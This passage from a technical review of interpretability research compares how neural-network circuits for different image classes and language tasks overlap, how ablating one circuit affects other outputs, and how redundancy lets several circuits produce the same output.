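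They also searched directly for circuits that separate a given pair of classes. For every pair they tried, most of the edges in these circuits also belonged to the circuits of both classes, even though the ten classes included unrelated things such as churches, golf balls and tench. This suggests a good deal of sharing. However, the count is on the high side, because an edge belonged to a class if any of the repeated searches for that class found it, and the set of edges from many searches is larger than any one circuit.

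### Nodes in DeiT-III

Zhang's vision transformer, DeiT-III, gives the clearest figures for how much nearly all classes share. In the unpruned model, the circuits of 100 classes each held 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000, at matched fidelity. The shared core held 2.66%, or about 2,000 nodes, which is about 14 times as many as chance would produce. At most 18% of an average circuit belongs to this core. Each of the remaining nodes is missing from the circuits of at least 11 of the 100 classes.

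Zhang doesn't report the average Jaccard similarity between classes, but the core gives a rough lower limit. If every core node belonged to all 100 circuits and the rest of each circuit's nodes were random, two circuits would share the 2.66% of nodes in the core and another 1.6% by chance, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.16. If each core node belonged to only 90 circuits, the similarity would be 0.14. Entirely random circuits of this size would have a similarity of 0.08. The other nodes in real circuits probably aren't random, and any tendency for the same nodes to recur across circuits would raise the similarity further.

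The upper reference point is again well below 1, at 0.65, the Jaccard similarity between circuits from two searches for the same class with the images in the same order. Even two runs with identical settings differed on about 3% of the nodes because calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable. For circuits of this size, that alone lowers the similarity to roughly 0.8. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits and of shared cores instead of drawing conclusions about individual nodes.

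Related classes overlapped more in DeiT-III too, but only slightly. Zhang had chosen the classes from 13 groups, such as birds, vehicles and food. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.023 higher for two classes from the same group than for two from different groups, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.033. The difference may be so small because the groups are broad. The mammals include the zebra and the killer whale, and the household objects include a grand piano and a candle, pairs that would probably overlap less than two breeds of corgi.

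The size of the core also depends on what the circuits have to do. In another version of the search, Zhang trained circuits to choose the correct label among all 1,000 classes, on images of their own class and others. The core then grew to 11.9% of the nodes. A circuit with this task has to keep whatever recognises the other classes, so all the circuits contain much of the same machinery. (The two versions differ in other ways as well, including the kind of mean ablation, so the task may not explain the whole increase.)

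When Zhang ran the search on all images of the class first and then on the other images, instead of shuffling them, the core on 20 classes shrank to 1.09% of the nodes. The circuits were also smaller and reproduced the model less closely. The 2.66% figure therefore depends on the search procedure, and other reasonable procedures could give a core several times larger or less than half the size.

### Overlap before training

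The circuits of related classes might overlap simply because their images look alike. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) provides a way to check this by comparing a trained vision transformer with one that has random weights. The paper uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs labelled with 100 classes and with 20 broader ones, such as fish, insects and people.

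Pochinkov and colleagues scored every MLP neuron for each broad class by comparing its average activity on that class with its average on all classes. In the trained model, they selected enough top-scoring neurons that removing them lowered accuracy on the class by a chosen amount. The sets contained 12.5% of the neurons on average. Nobody tested whether these sets were sufficient for the decision, so they aren't class circuits. The researchers measured overlap as directed containment, the share of one class's set that also belongs to another's, which would be about 12.5% by chance for sets of average size.

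Pairs of classes that shared many neurons in the random network tended to share many in the trained one too. An untrained network has not learned any classes, so its overlaps must come from the images and the network's architecture. Two classes with similar colours and textures will activate many of the same neurons even when the weights are random.

Training made very high overlaps less common, and overlaps fell furthest between classes that look unrelated. Some related classes that had shared few neurons before training, such as the two groups of vehicles, shared many more afterward. The network therefore seems to have learned some of the overlap between related classes, while some was there before training. It is hard to say how much was learned, because Pochinkov and colleagues used only one random network and show the overlaps as heat maps.

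This is a particular problem for methods that select neurons by activity. A search for sufficient circuits instead identifies the parts the network needs for its decision, and an untrained network makes no meaningful decisions about classes. But similar images could affect this search too. If both corgi breeds excite the same early neurons, their circuits may share those neurons whether or not training has organised the network by class.

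Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for one class lie close together. They divided each MLP layer into 96 equal clusters of neurons with similar incoming weights and counted how many selected neurons fell into each. The selected neurons were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained network than in the random one, most clearly in the early layers. Two classes can concentrate their neurons in the same clusters, so this doesn't mean the classes were separate there.

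### Which figures can be compared

The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects size and overlap.

| Study | Parts counted | Share kept | Value given to removed parts | Baseline for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrade and Konkle | single connections in AlexNet | 54.7% | zero | none |
| Andrade and colleagues, 2025 | single connections in AlexNet | 5.0% (median) | zero | none |
| Andrade and colleagues, 2026 | single connections in AlexNet | 6% | zero | none |
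| Żukowska and colleagues | edges between heads and MLP blocks in ViT-B and OpenCLIP | under 10% in ViT-B | value on the picture without the object | repeated searches for one class |
| Zhang | nodes in DeiT-III | 15.0% | mean | random circuits, and repeated searches for one class |

The density of a circuit depends on what one counts, even in a single model, so the third column doesn't show that AlexNet uses a smaller part of its network for each class than DeiT-III does. Zhang's circuits contain 15.0% of all nodes but only 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP neurons. They contain 22.8% of the weights, under a rule that in most places includes every weight leading into one of the circuit's nodes. On 20 of the classes, choosing the best of three settings of the size penalty reduced the circuits to 9.2% of the nodes with no loss of fidelity.

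Circuits made of coarser parts are also more likely to overlap. An edge between two transformer blocks carries hundreds of numbers for each image patch, and two classes count as sharing the edge even if they use different numbers on it. In AlexNet, a connection links one unit to another, so two classes can use the same pair of layers without sharing any connections.

The tests also differ in what a circuit must compute. In the AlexNet test, the full network supplies the logits of all the competing classes, whereas Zhang's circuits must compute the strongest competitor's logit themselves. Parts that help compute many logits may therefore belong to Zhang's shared core but be unnecessary in an AlexNet circuit. This difference alone could make the AlexNet circuits look smaller and more separate.

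Testing a circuit only on its own class can mislead even more, as a study of federated learning illustrates. In federated learning, several clients train copies of a network on their own data, and a server averages the copies. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) examines a small network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with the classes distributed very unevenly among the clients. The averaged network recognised none of the cat images, but a circuit of 41 of its 448 channels labelled all of them as cats. The paper presents this as evidence that the network still contains a working pathway for cats. But the test used only cat images, so it couldn't show whether the circuit also labels other images as cats. The circuit also contradicts the full network on every cat image. It isn't a class circuit in the sense used here, and its size can't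 be compared with Zhang's.

The study's overlap figures compare circuits for the same class in different clients' networks, so they don't measure overlap between classes either. The Jaccard similarity was about 0.80 when the clients had similar data and about 0.45 when their data were very uneven.

Zhang's core consists of nodes in at least 90% of the circuits. If the same threshold is applied to AlexNet's connections, the core is proportionally much larger in layer 1 than in layer 6. In layer 6, the average connection belongs to 52 of the 1,000 circuits, so at most 5.8% of connections can belong to 900 or more; a larger share would push the average above 52. In layer 1, circuits keep 93% of the weights, so at least 30% of connections must belong to that many. The DeiT-III figure of 2.66% covers all layers together, so it can't show whether the core there is also concentrated near the input.

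Related classes share more edges in OpenCLIP and more nodes in DeiT-III than unrelated classes do, and the division between animate and inanimate classes in AlexNet suggests the same pattern. This pattern is easier to compare across studies than any single overlap number, because each study only has to compare pairs of classes within one model. The studies used different kinds of ablation, so the choice of ablation is unlikely to have produced the result. None of them measured how much of the extra sharing an untrained network would show.

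The similarities between repeated searches are also roughly comparable, at 0.6 to 0.8 in Żukowska and colleagues' study and 0.65 in Zhang's. Chance hardly affects either figure, since it would produce a similarity below 0.1 at these densities. Żukowska and colleagues drew new images for each search, while Zhang kept the order of the images fixed. Still, in both studies, a similarity of about 0.65 between the circuits of two classes would be no lower than the similarity that two searches for a single class can produce.

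## Does damage to one circuit spread to other outputs?

An overlap figure counts the parts that two circuits share, but it doesn't show how much either class depends on them. Someone who wants to edit the alligator circuit needs to know how the edit will affect the classification of revolvers. The direct test is to remove one circuit and measure accuracy on the other class.

### Cross-ablation and transfer

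In cross-ablation, one ablates the circuit for output i, leaves the rest of the network intact and records how far accuracy falls on output j. This drop is D(i, j). Li and Subramani summarize the drops with a specificity gap:

gap(j) = D(j, j) − the average of D(i, j) over all other circuits i

A gap of 60 points means that j drops 60 points more when its own circuit is removed than it does on average when another output's circuit is removed. One can also compute the gap by removing only j's circuit and subtracting the average drop in the other outputs from the drop in j. The two versions can differ for a single output, but their averages over all outputs are equal.

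A transfer test, the opposite of cross-ablation, keeps circuit i, ablates everything else and runs examples of output j. High accuracy means circuit i contains everything j needs, whereas a large drop in accuracy under cross-ablation means circuit i contains something j needs.

The circuits of classes A and C in the toy network share only unit g and have a Jaccard similarity of 1/8. Yet zero-ablating A's circuit (g and a) leaves C with a score of 1⅓ on its own images, below the threshold of 3. Zero-ablating C's circuit leaves A with a score of 1.

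Suppose another network with the same threshold has classes P and Q, whose circuits contain ten units each. The circuits share eight units, each of which adds 0.01 to both classes' scores. The other two units in each circuit each add 1.75 to their own class's score. P therefore scores 3.58 on its images, and removing Q's circuit lowers that score by only 0.08. These circuits aren't minimal, but a search that keeps the ten highest-scoring units would find them.

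| Circuit removed | Jaccard similarity of the pair | Drop on its own class | Drop on the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's or C's | 1/8 | 100 points | 100 points |
| P's or Q's | 2/3 | 100 points | 0 |

The specificity gap is 0 for the pair that shares little and 100 points for the pair that shares a lot. Transfer fails for both pairs. A's circuit alone gives C a score of 2, because g is necessary but not sufficient for C. P's circuit alone gives Q a score of 0.08.

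A gap is hard to interpret without the output's own drop, because a gap of 0 can also mean that removing the circuit does no damage. Under mean ablation, B's circuit in the toy network is a single b unit. Ablating it leaves B with a score of 3⅓, because the other b unit still works. B's own drop is therefore 0, and B's drop is also 0 when any other class's circuit is removed.

### Whole blocks or single neurons

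Some of the most severe cross-ablation tests were done on language models. Li and Subramani used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, answering questions about the colours of objects, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes they kept for at least half of the examples. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. This tests whether a circuit is necessary but not whether it is sufficient, so these circuits meet a different standard from class circuits.

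They did this with the scoring methods EAP-IG and RelP, which both refine the activation-times-gradient score. The figures in the table are averages over five models, except the neuron overlap, which is a maximum.

| Nodes | Scoring method | Jaccard similarity between tasks | Gap under zero ablation | Gap under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
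| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | about 0.38 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | at most 0.19, except for the science questions | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | at most 0.19, except for the science questions | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The same models therefore look unspecialized when the nodes are heads and blocks, but fairly specialized when the nodes are neurons. If addition uses some of an MLP block's neurons and science questions use others, both tasks' circuits contain the block, and ablating it harms both. The apparent lack of specialization at the level of blocks doesn't show that the tasks rely on the same computation.

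The size of the damage also makes a gap unlikely. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain roughly 19 to 24 of them, depending on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 blocks. A language model probably could not still answer science questions without most of its MLP blocks.

Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of nodes from outside it, matched in number and type. Removing the EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks reduced accuracy more than removing the random sets did, by a margin of 56% of baseline accuracy, which suggests that the circuits matter. But when a circuit includes 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, only two remain for the random set, so the match can't be exact.

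Circuits made up of individual neurons are more specific, but removing one task's circuit still harms other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, these circuits contained about 2,240 neurons on average, or 1% of the total. When a task's own circuit was removed, addition lost all of its accuracy, and the colour and science questions lost 55% to 72% of theirs. When another task's circuit was removed, the average loss was 26% to 31%.

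This damage is large given how little the circuits overlap, possibly because the circuits are incomplete. Examples of the same task relied on such different neurons that the task's circuit typically covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example. Another task's circuit may include some of the missing neurons.

The gap also depends on circuit size. When Li and Subramani kept 30% of the neurons for each example instead of 10%, the average gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. Among the circuits of heads and blocks, the smallest addition circuits, built from the top 1% of nodes, were specific in most models. Two studies that use different circuit sizes could therefore find different levels of specificity even if they use the same kind of node.

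#### Tasks without a gap

The IOI sentence-completion task is an exception to the neuron results. The model reads a sentence in which two people meet and one gives something to the other, and it must name the recipient. Removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged, so there was no gap.

Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B used dictionary features in place of neurons. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%. But removing each sentence's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence's template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. Similarly, if different photographs of alligators depend on different units, a class circuit averaged over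 many photographs could miss some of those units.

In Gemma 2 2B, the average gap for neuron circuits was 29.7% of baseline accuracy. That average includes IOI and the true-or-false task, neither of which showed a gap. Baseline accuracy on the true-or-false task was only 51%, so it had almost no room to fall. If both gaps were zero, the average gap for the other four tasks was about 45%.

Circuits built from dictionary features were no more specific than those built from neurons. They had about a tenth as many nodes, but their average gap was almost the same, at 28.3%.

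#### Which nodes do the damage

To find which nodes caused the damage, Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into the nodes that both tasks shared and the nodes that belonged to only one. They did this for heads and MLP blocks, counting only nodes that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared nodes did the most damage to every task except addition. Removing the nodes found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

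For the remaining five tasks, removing the nodes found only in a task's own circuit harmed other tasks about as much as it harmed that task, or more. Removing a node can therefore harm a task even if the node is not in that task's circuit. The circuit may have left out a node that the task needs, or zero ablation may have disrupted later layers.

### Phantom specialization

Circuits can also differ when the network is doing the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and must continue with D. The rule stays the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture weighted by frequency.

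The search used resampling to test edges one at a time in five Pythia language models. Three runs for each model and set of words gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for pairs from the same band. This difference is small but statistically reliable, and all five models showed a difference.

If these circuits were specialized, they should work less well on other bands. In the largest model, accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was at most about 3 points in any model. The circuits look adapted to particular inputs, but there is no reliable evidence from the tests that they compute different things. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization.

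Makou and colleagues also examined the edges outside the core, which they define as the edges found under all five conditions. Edges peculiar to one condition scored 0% alone. But when Makou and colleagues added them to the core in the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of these gains, called transfer efficiency, is

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

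It was 97% in the largest model and 81% in the smallest. Adding random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

However, in all five models, the gains on the edges' own bands equal the difference in accuracy between the core and the complete circuits to two decimal places. This suggests that the added edges included all of a circuit's edges outside the core, not just those found under one condition. If so, some of them also belonged to other bands' circuits and would be expected to help on those bands. The test of complete circuits avoids this problem and is better evidence.

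Transfer was also less uniform under mean ablation. In the largest model, ablating the same edges added 14 points on their own band and 9 on the others, a ratio of 66%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

To check that their test could detect specialization, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablating groups of nodes confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, while recall depended on MLP blocks in those layers. Circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges particular to one rule didn't help with the other.

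The copying result also held for a grammar task, choosing between "is" and "are", where transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. But these tests all treat each edge as a single part, so they could miss specialization among the features it carries.

Transfer also looks better if the test keeps connections outside the circuit. Many studies keep all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the core's accuracy on the copying task by 85 points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Node circuits have a similar problem because they keep every connection between the selected nodes. Successful transfer between two node circuits is therefore weaker evidence that they contain the same pathway.

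### When transfer works in only one direction

A circuit for one task can perform a second task even when the second task's circuit cannot perform the first. Among the ten string-editing circuits studied by Mondorf and colleagues, most pairs had a Jaccard similarity between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuit for repeating a string copied strings with 90% accuracy, and the circuit for swapping the first and last symbols also copied well, but the copying circuit could neither repeat nor swap. This fits the earlier finding that the copying circuit is largely embedded in the others.

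Circuits that overlapped more didn't necessarily transfer better. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end had similarities of 0.36 to 0.42, among the highest in the study, but transferred less well than other circuits. For example, the swapping circuit reversed strings correctly only 27% of the time, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit.

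Even a transfer score can mislead when two tasks have similar answers. Mondorf and colleagues ran the copying circuit on the swapping task and compared its predictions with the full model's, on a scale where 1 means identical predictions. The circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output, where most symbols are the same whether one copies the string or swaps its ends, but only 0.01 at the positions where the answers differ.

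The replacement values may also have contributed to these failures. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copying circuit on swapping examples, they kept the ablated nodes at their average values from copying examples. Any ablated node that signals which task to perform would therefore have kept signaling copying.

Combining two circuits sometimes produced an ability that neither had alone. The union of the repeating and reversing circuits, for example, could echo a string (copy it and then add its last symbol again) with 78% accuracy. But the union of the swapping and reversing circuits reversed strings with only 45% accuracy, about half the reversing circuit's own rate. Adding a second circuit can therefore damage the first one's output without removing any of the first one's nodes.

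### From language tasks to image classes

In class circuits too, shared parts may or may not matter, different parts may perform the same function, and the choice of nodes can create or remove a specificity gap. But the size of the gaps in language models is a poor guide to their size in classifiers, because the six tasks differ in format as well as content. For example, adding numbers and completing a sentence with a name require different kinds of input and answer.

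Li and Subramani found more overlap between tasks with matching formats. The neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. Two classes in an image classifier also share a format, since every input is a photograph and every output is a label from the same list. Their neuron circuits may therefore show a smaller gap than the 27 to 29 points in language models. The comparison is imperfect because two classes always have different right answers, while the two sets of science questions share the same answer letters.

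A classifier assigns each input to one class, so damaging one class's circuit can also improve accuracy on another class. If a network often mistakes crocodiles for alligators, removing the alligator circuit may raise accuracy on crocodiles. In Kawamura and colleagues' audio model, accuracy on country and pop improved in this way after an ablation, whereas random ablation had smaller and more scattered effects.

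An average drop in accuracy can hide changes in individual classes. Suppose removing the alligator circuit raises accuracy on crocodiles by 10 points and lowers it on lizards by 10. The average drop across the two classes is 0, although accuracy changed on both. For a classifier, one therefore needs the full table of drops, including the negative ones, which are gains in accuracy.

An ordinary classifier picks the class with the highest score, so damage to a shared part changes its prediction only if it changes the differences between scores. In the toy network, removing A's circuit breaks class C because C's score falls below the threshold. If the network picked the highest score instead, C's images would still be classified correctly, with a score of 1⅓ for C and 0 for the other classes, because losing g lowers all three scores equally.

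Those differences can also reveal damage before accuracy changes. If C's lead over its strongest competitor shrinks from 5 to 1, the classifier may still get every decision right, but further damage could more easily reverse some of them. Żukowska and colleagues use a logit difference to decide which edges to prune, because it relates directly to the model's decision boundary. Using a similar measure in cross-ablation between classes would make the test more sensitive to damage.

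A transfer test needs more changes. An alligator circuit should classify nearly all revolver photographs as "not alligator", so a circuit that gave that output for every image would pass. The test must instead keep the final weights for all classes, run revolver photographs through the earlier nodes of the alligator circuit, and check whether "revolver" gets the highest score. If the circuit kept only its own edges into the alligator score, transfer would fail however much the two classes' circuits overlapped in earlier layers. The replacement values for ablated nodes should come from images of all classes, because otherwise those nodes might keep signalling "alligator".

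The closest counterpart to phantom specialization is a comparison within one class, such as alligators in water and alligators on grass. Two different classes must differ at least in their final weights, but differences between their circuits in earlier layers could still be phantom. One test would be to add the nodes found only in the alligator circuit to the core shared by all classes, again keeping every class's final weights. If this improved the recognition of revolvers as much as that of alligators, those nodes would not be specific to alligators.

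## Redundancy: several circuits for the same output

Two searches for the circuit of one class can return different nodes because the search is unreliable or because the network is redundant, meaning that more than one set of nodes is sufficient for the same output. A simple counting rule covers classes B and C of the toy network, which are both redundant even though only B has a very small circuit.

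### Outputs that need k of n units

Suppose an output fires whenever at least k out of n interchangeable units are on, and an ablated unit counts as off. A set of units is then sufficient if it has at least k members. It is minimal if it has exactly k, because dropping one more leaves k − 1. Any k units will do, so the number of minimal circuits is "n choose k":

n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

Each disjoint circuit uses k units, so there can be at most n/k of them, rounded down. Breaking the output requires leaving at most k − 1 units intact, which takes n − k + 1 ablations.

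The toy classes fit this rule except for unit g, which all three need under zero ablation. The last row adds a made-up output that needs all eight of its units.

| Output | Rule | Units in a minimal circuit | Minimal circuits | Most disjoint circuits | Ablations that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 of 8 | 6 | 28 | 1 | 3 |
| C under mean ablation | 5 of 8 | 5 | 56 | 1 | 4 |
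| made-up | 8 of 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B's two units are copies, so either one alone forms a circuit. C is redundantly distributed over eight units, any six of which form a circuit. The network can therefore lose any two c units, but a six-unit circuit needs all of its units. With k = 6 units needed out of n = 8, any two of C's circuits share at least 2k − n = 4 units. In a larger version that needs 600 of 800 units, the network could lose any 200, but the smallest circuit would still contain 600, which is one way for an output to have no small circuit.

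Engineers call a 1-of-n rule an OR gate and an n-of-n rule an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. A search for a minimal circuit therefore keeps one copy and discards the rest, so its result can't show how many copies there were.

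### What joint ablation reveals

One can detect copies by ablating units together and comparing the drop in accuracy with the sum of the drops from ablating each unit alone. The table shows these drops in percentage points, measured on images of the class.

| Units removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 and b2, on B images | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| g and a, on A images | 200 | 100 | −100 |
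| c1 and c2, on C images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c1, c2 and c3, on C images | 0 | 100 | +100 |

Removing two redundant circuits together does more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, because when only one is removed, the other still produces the output. When both parts are necessary for the output, removing them together does less damage than that sum, because removing either one is enough to destroy the output.

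*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention in a simulation of the neurons that control walking in a fruit fly. Removing either of two necessary neurons lowered a measure of rhythmic movement by 0.91, and removing both lowered it no further, so the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops is about −0.89. The paper's search method also removes neurons in groups, then checks whether all the groups that can be removed individually can be removed together. This check failed 73% of the time in small test systems with a redundant pair and 75% of the time in those with a k-of-n rule. It never failed in systems where effects add up or where both members of a pair are necessary.

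Removing units in pairs doesn't reveal class C's redundancy, which appears only when three c units are removed together. In general, the test has to remove n − k + 1 units at once. Zhang's vision transformer has about 68 trillion possible triplets of nodes, too many to test them all.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid much of this work by starting from a set of nodes already known to matter. They ablate that set, measure the effect of also ablating each remaining node, and subtract that node's effect in the intact model. Once c1 and c2 are ablated, the effect of ablating any one of the remaining c units rises from 0 to 100 points. The number of tests grows only linearly with the number of nodes, but the method depends on the choice of starting set, since starting with c1 alone would reveal nothing about the other seven c units.

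Gong and colleagues also prove that scores measured in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant node. A backup that is inactive until something else fails can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a node that never does anything.

The result of a joint test also depends on what one measures. Removing both b1 and b2 changes B's score by exactly the sum of their separate effects, but the decision changes only when both are removed, as it would if they were two copies of the same unit. This redundancy comes from the threshold, so a test that records only scores would miss it.

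### A less-than-additive result in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, interprets joint effects the other way round. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov chose dictionary features linked to biological processes such as cell division, ablated them singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured how far features in the last layer shifted. The measure was Cohen's d, which divides an average shift by the spread of the values. For three features, the redundancy ratio is

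R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov concludes that the features carry copies of the same information, and that this redundancy increases as more of them are removed.

But copies that cover for each other should give a ratio above 1, while parts that depend on each other should give a ratio below 1. Such dependence is likely here because each triplet has one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may feed the later ones.

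The fall in Kendiukhov's ratio from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets isn't evidence of deeper redundancy, because a chain of features with no copies gives almost the same values. Suppose a signal passes through three features in turn, and ablating any one of them halves it. Ablating one feature removes 50% of the signal, two 75% and three 87.5%. The ratio of the combined loss to the sum of the individual losses is then 75/100 = 0.75 for pairs and 87.5/150 = 0.58 for triplets.

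The absolute values in the formula can also lower the ratio. If ablating A raises a target by 2 and ablating B lowers it by 1, ablating both raises it by 1 when the effects are additive. The ratio is then 1/3, even though neither feature duplicates the other.

One of the eight triplets combined features for DNA repair with features for cell division. If the low ratios came from features that duplicate each other within one process, this triplet should have had a higher ratio than the rest. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average, but one triplet isn't enough to rule out that explanation.

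Only 7 of 5,000 measured responses to ablating features together were larger than the sum of the separate effects. This is better evidence that the tested features rarely compensate for each other than for Kendiukhov's inference that no later feature requires several of them at once. If a later feature required all three ablated features, ablating any one would switch it off, so the combined effect would be 1/3 of the sum of the separate effects.

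The interpretation holds if "redundant" means only that a second ablation repeats damage already done by the first. It would hold in the stronger sense if the experiment had started with all the features ablated and then restored them. In the toy network with g in place, restoring either b1 or b2 alone rescues every B image, so restoring both rescues no more. Restoring copies therefore gives a ratio of 1/2.

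### Evidence that circuits are not unique

Joint ablation shows that parts can replace each other, but demonstrating this directly requires finding several circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

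These 85 circuits are sufficient but not necessarily minimal, so counting them overstates the redundancy. A network with one minimal circuit and six irrelevant edges would have 2⁶ = 64 sufficient circuits, one for each way of keeping or dropping those edges. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

They then counted the ways to interpret the circuits as combinations of logic gates. The median number rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. When they trained a network of fixed size to compute more functions at once, the median fell until the number of functions reached four, then showed no clear change. A classifier with many classes may likewise have less spare capacity for each class, but a network with three units per layer is weak evidence about one with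 1,000 classes.

Méloux and colleagues came closest to testing an image classifier with a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers were too large to search, so they searched only the last few, which contain three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that worked on the values arriving from the first layers. Joining any of these circuits to the intact first layers gives a sufficient circuit for the whole network.

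#### Two circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes IOI sentences with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. That is roughly twice the similarity expected by chance at these densities (about 0.019), though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance.

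The test was lenient because it required only that the right name get a higher probability than the wrong one. Training a mask on correct answers can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use, as Zhang's experiment with a false rule showed. Chen and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the strictness of the test matters. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when the circuits only had to favor the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible word.

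They also found three edges that behave like a 2-of-3 output in the full model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain from the input through an MLP block and an attention head to the output, and cutting one link in a chain should do as much harm as cutting two. The edges evidently fit the 2-of-3 pattern without being three interchangeable units, so the accuracy results don't identify the mechanism behind them.

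#### Confidence and the number of alternatives

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons in small language models. Yavuz asked the models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz overwrote the neurons with the values they take when the question is just who the main character is. Overwriting all 12 made the models prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, but overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

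The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident, which Yavuz measured by how far the right answer's logit exceeded that of the intermediate name. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where this lead was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger. (Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.)

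Differences in the size of the lead could produce this pattern even if the neurons are organised in the same way. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 2, any three neurons reverse it, so the 12 can be divided into four separate trios that each reverse it. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The real effects were close to additive, so this arithmetic roughly applies.

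A subset that changes the answer also differs from a circuit that preserves it. In the k-of-n family, breaking the output takes n − k + 1 units. Any single unit can therefore break the 8-of-8 output, which gives it eight disjoint breaking sets, while an output with two copies has only one. Many disjoint breaking sets can thus indicate a fragile answer. Yavuz's results are harder to classify because the overwritten values raised the logit of "Simba" as well as lowering that of "Scar", so some of the subsets may be alternative ways of producing the new answer.

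Yavuz selected neurons by the measured or estimated effect of changing each one alone, so the experiment might also have missed neurons that have perfect copies.

Another group of 12 neurons shows how easily disjoint subsets with similar effects can arise. Zero-ablating the group lowered the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, and for 8 of 10 questions, disjoint subsets each had at least half of that effect. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like unit g, these neurons supply a nearly constant signal. Their effects add up almost perfectly, so it isn't surprising that separate halves of the group each have about half the effect, and this doesn't make the halves alternative ways of recalling a capital.

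#### Tolerance and the number of alternatives

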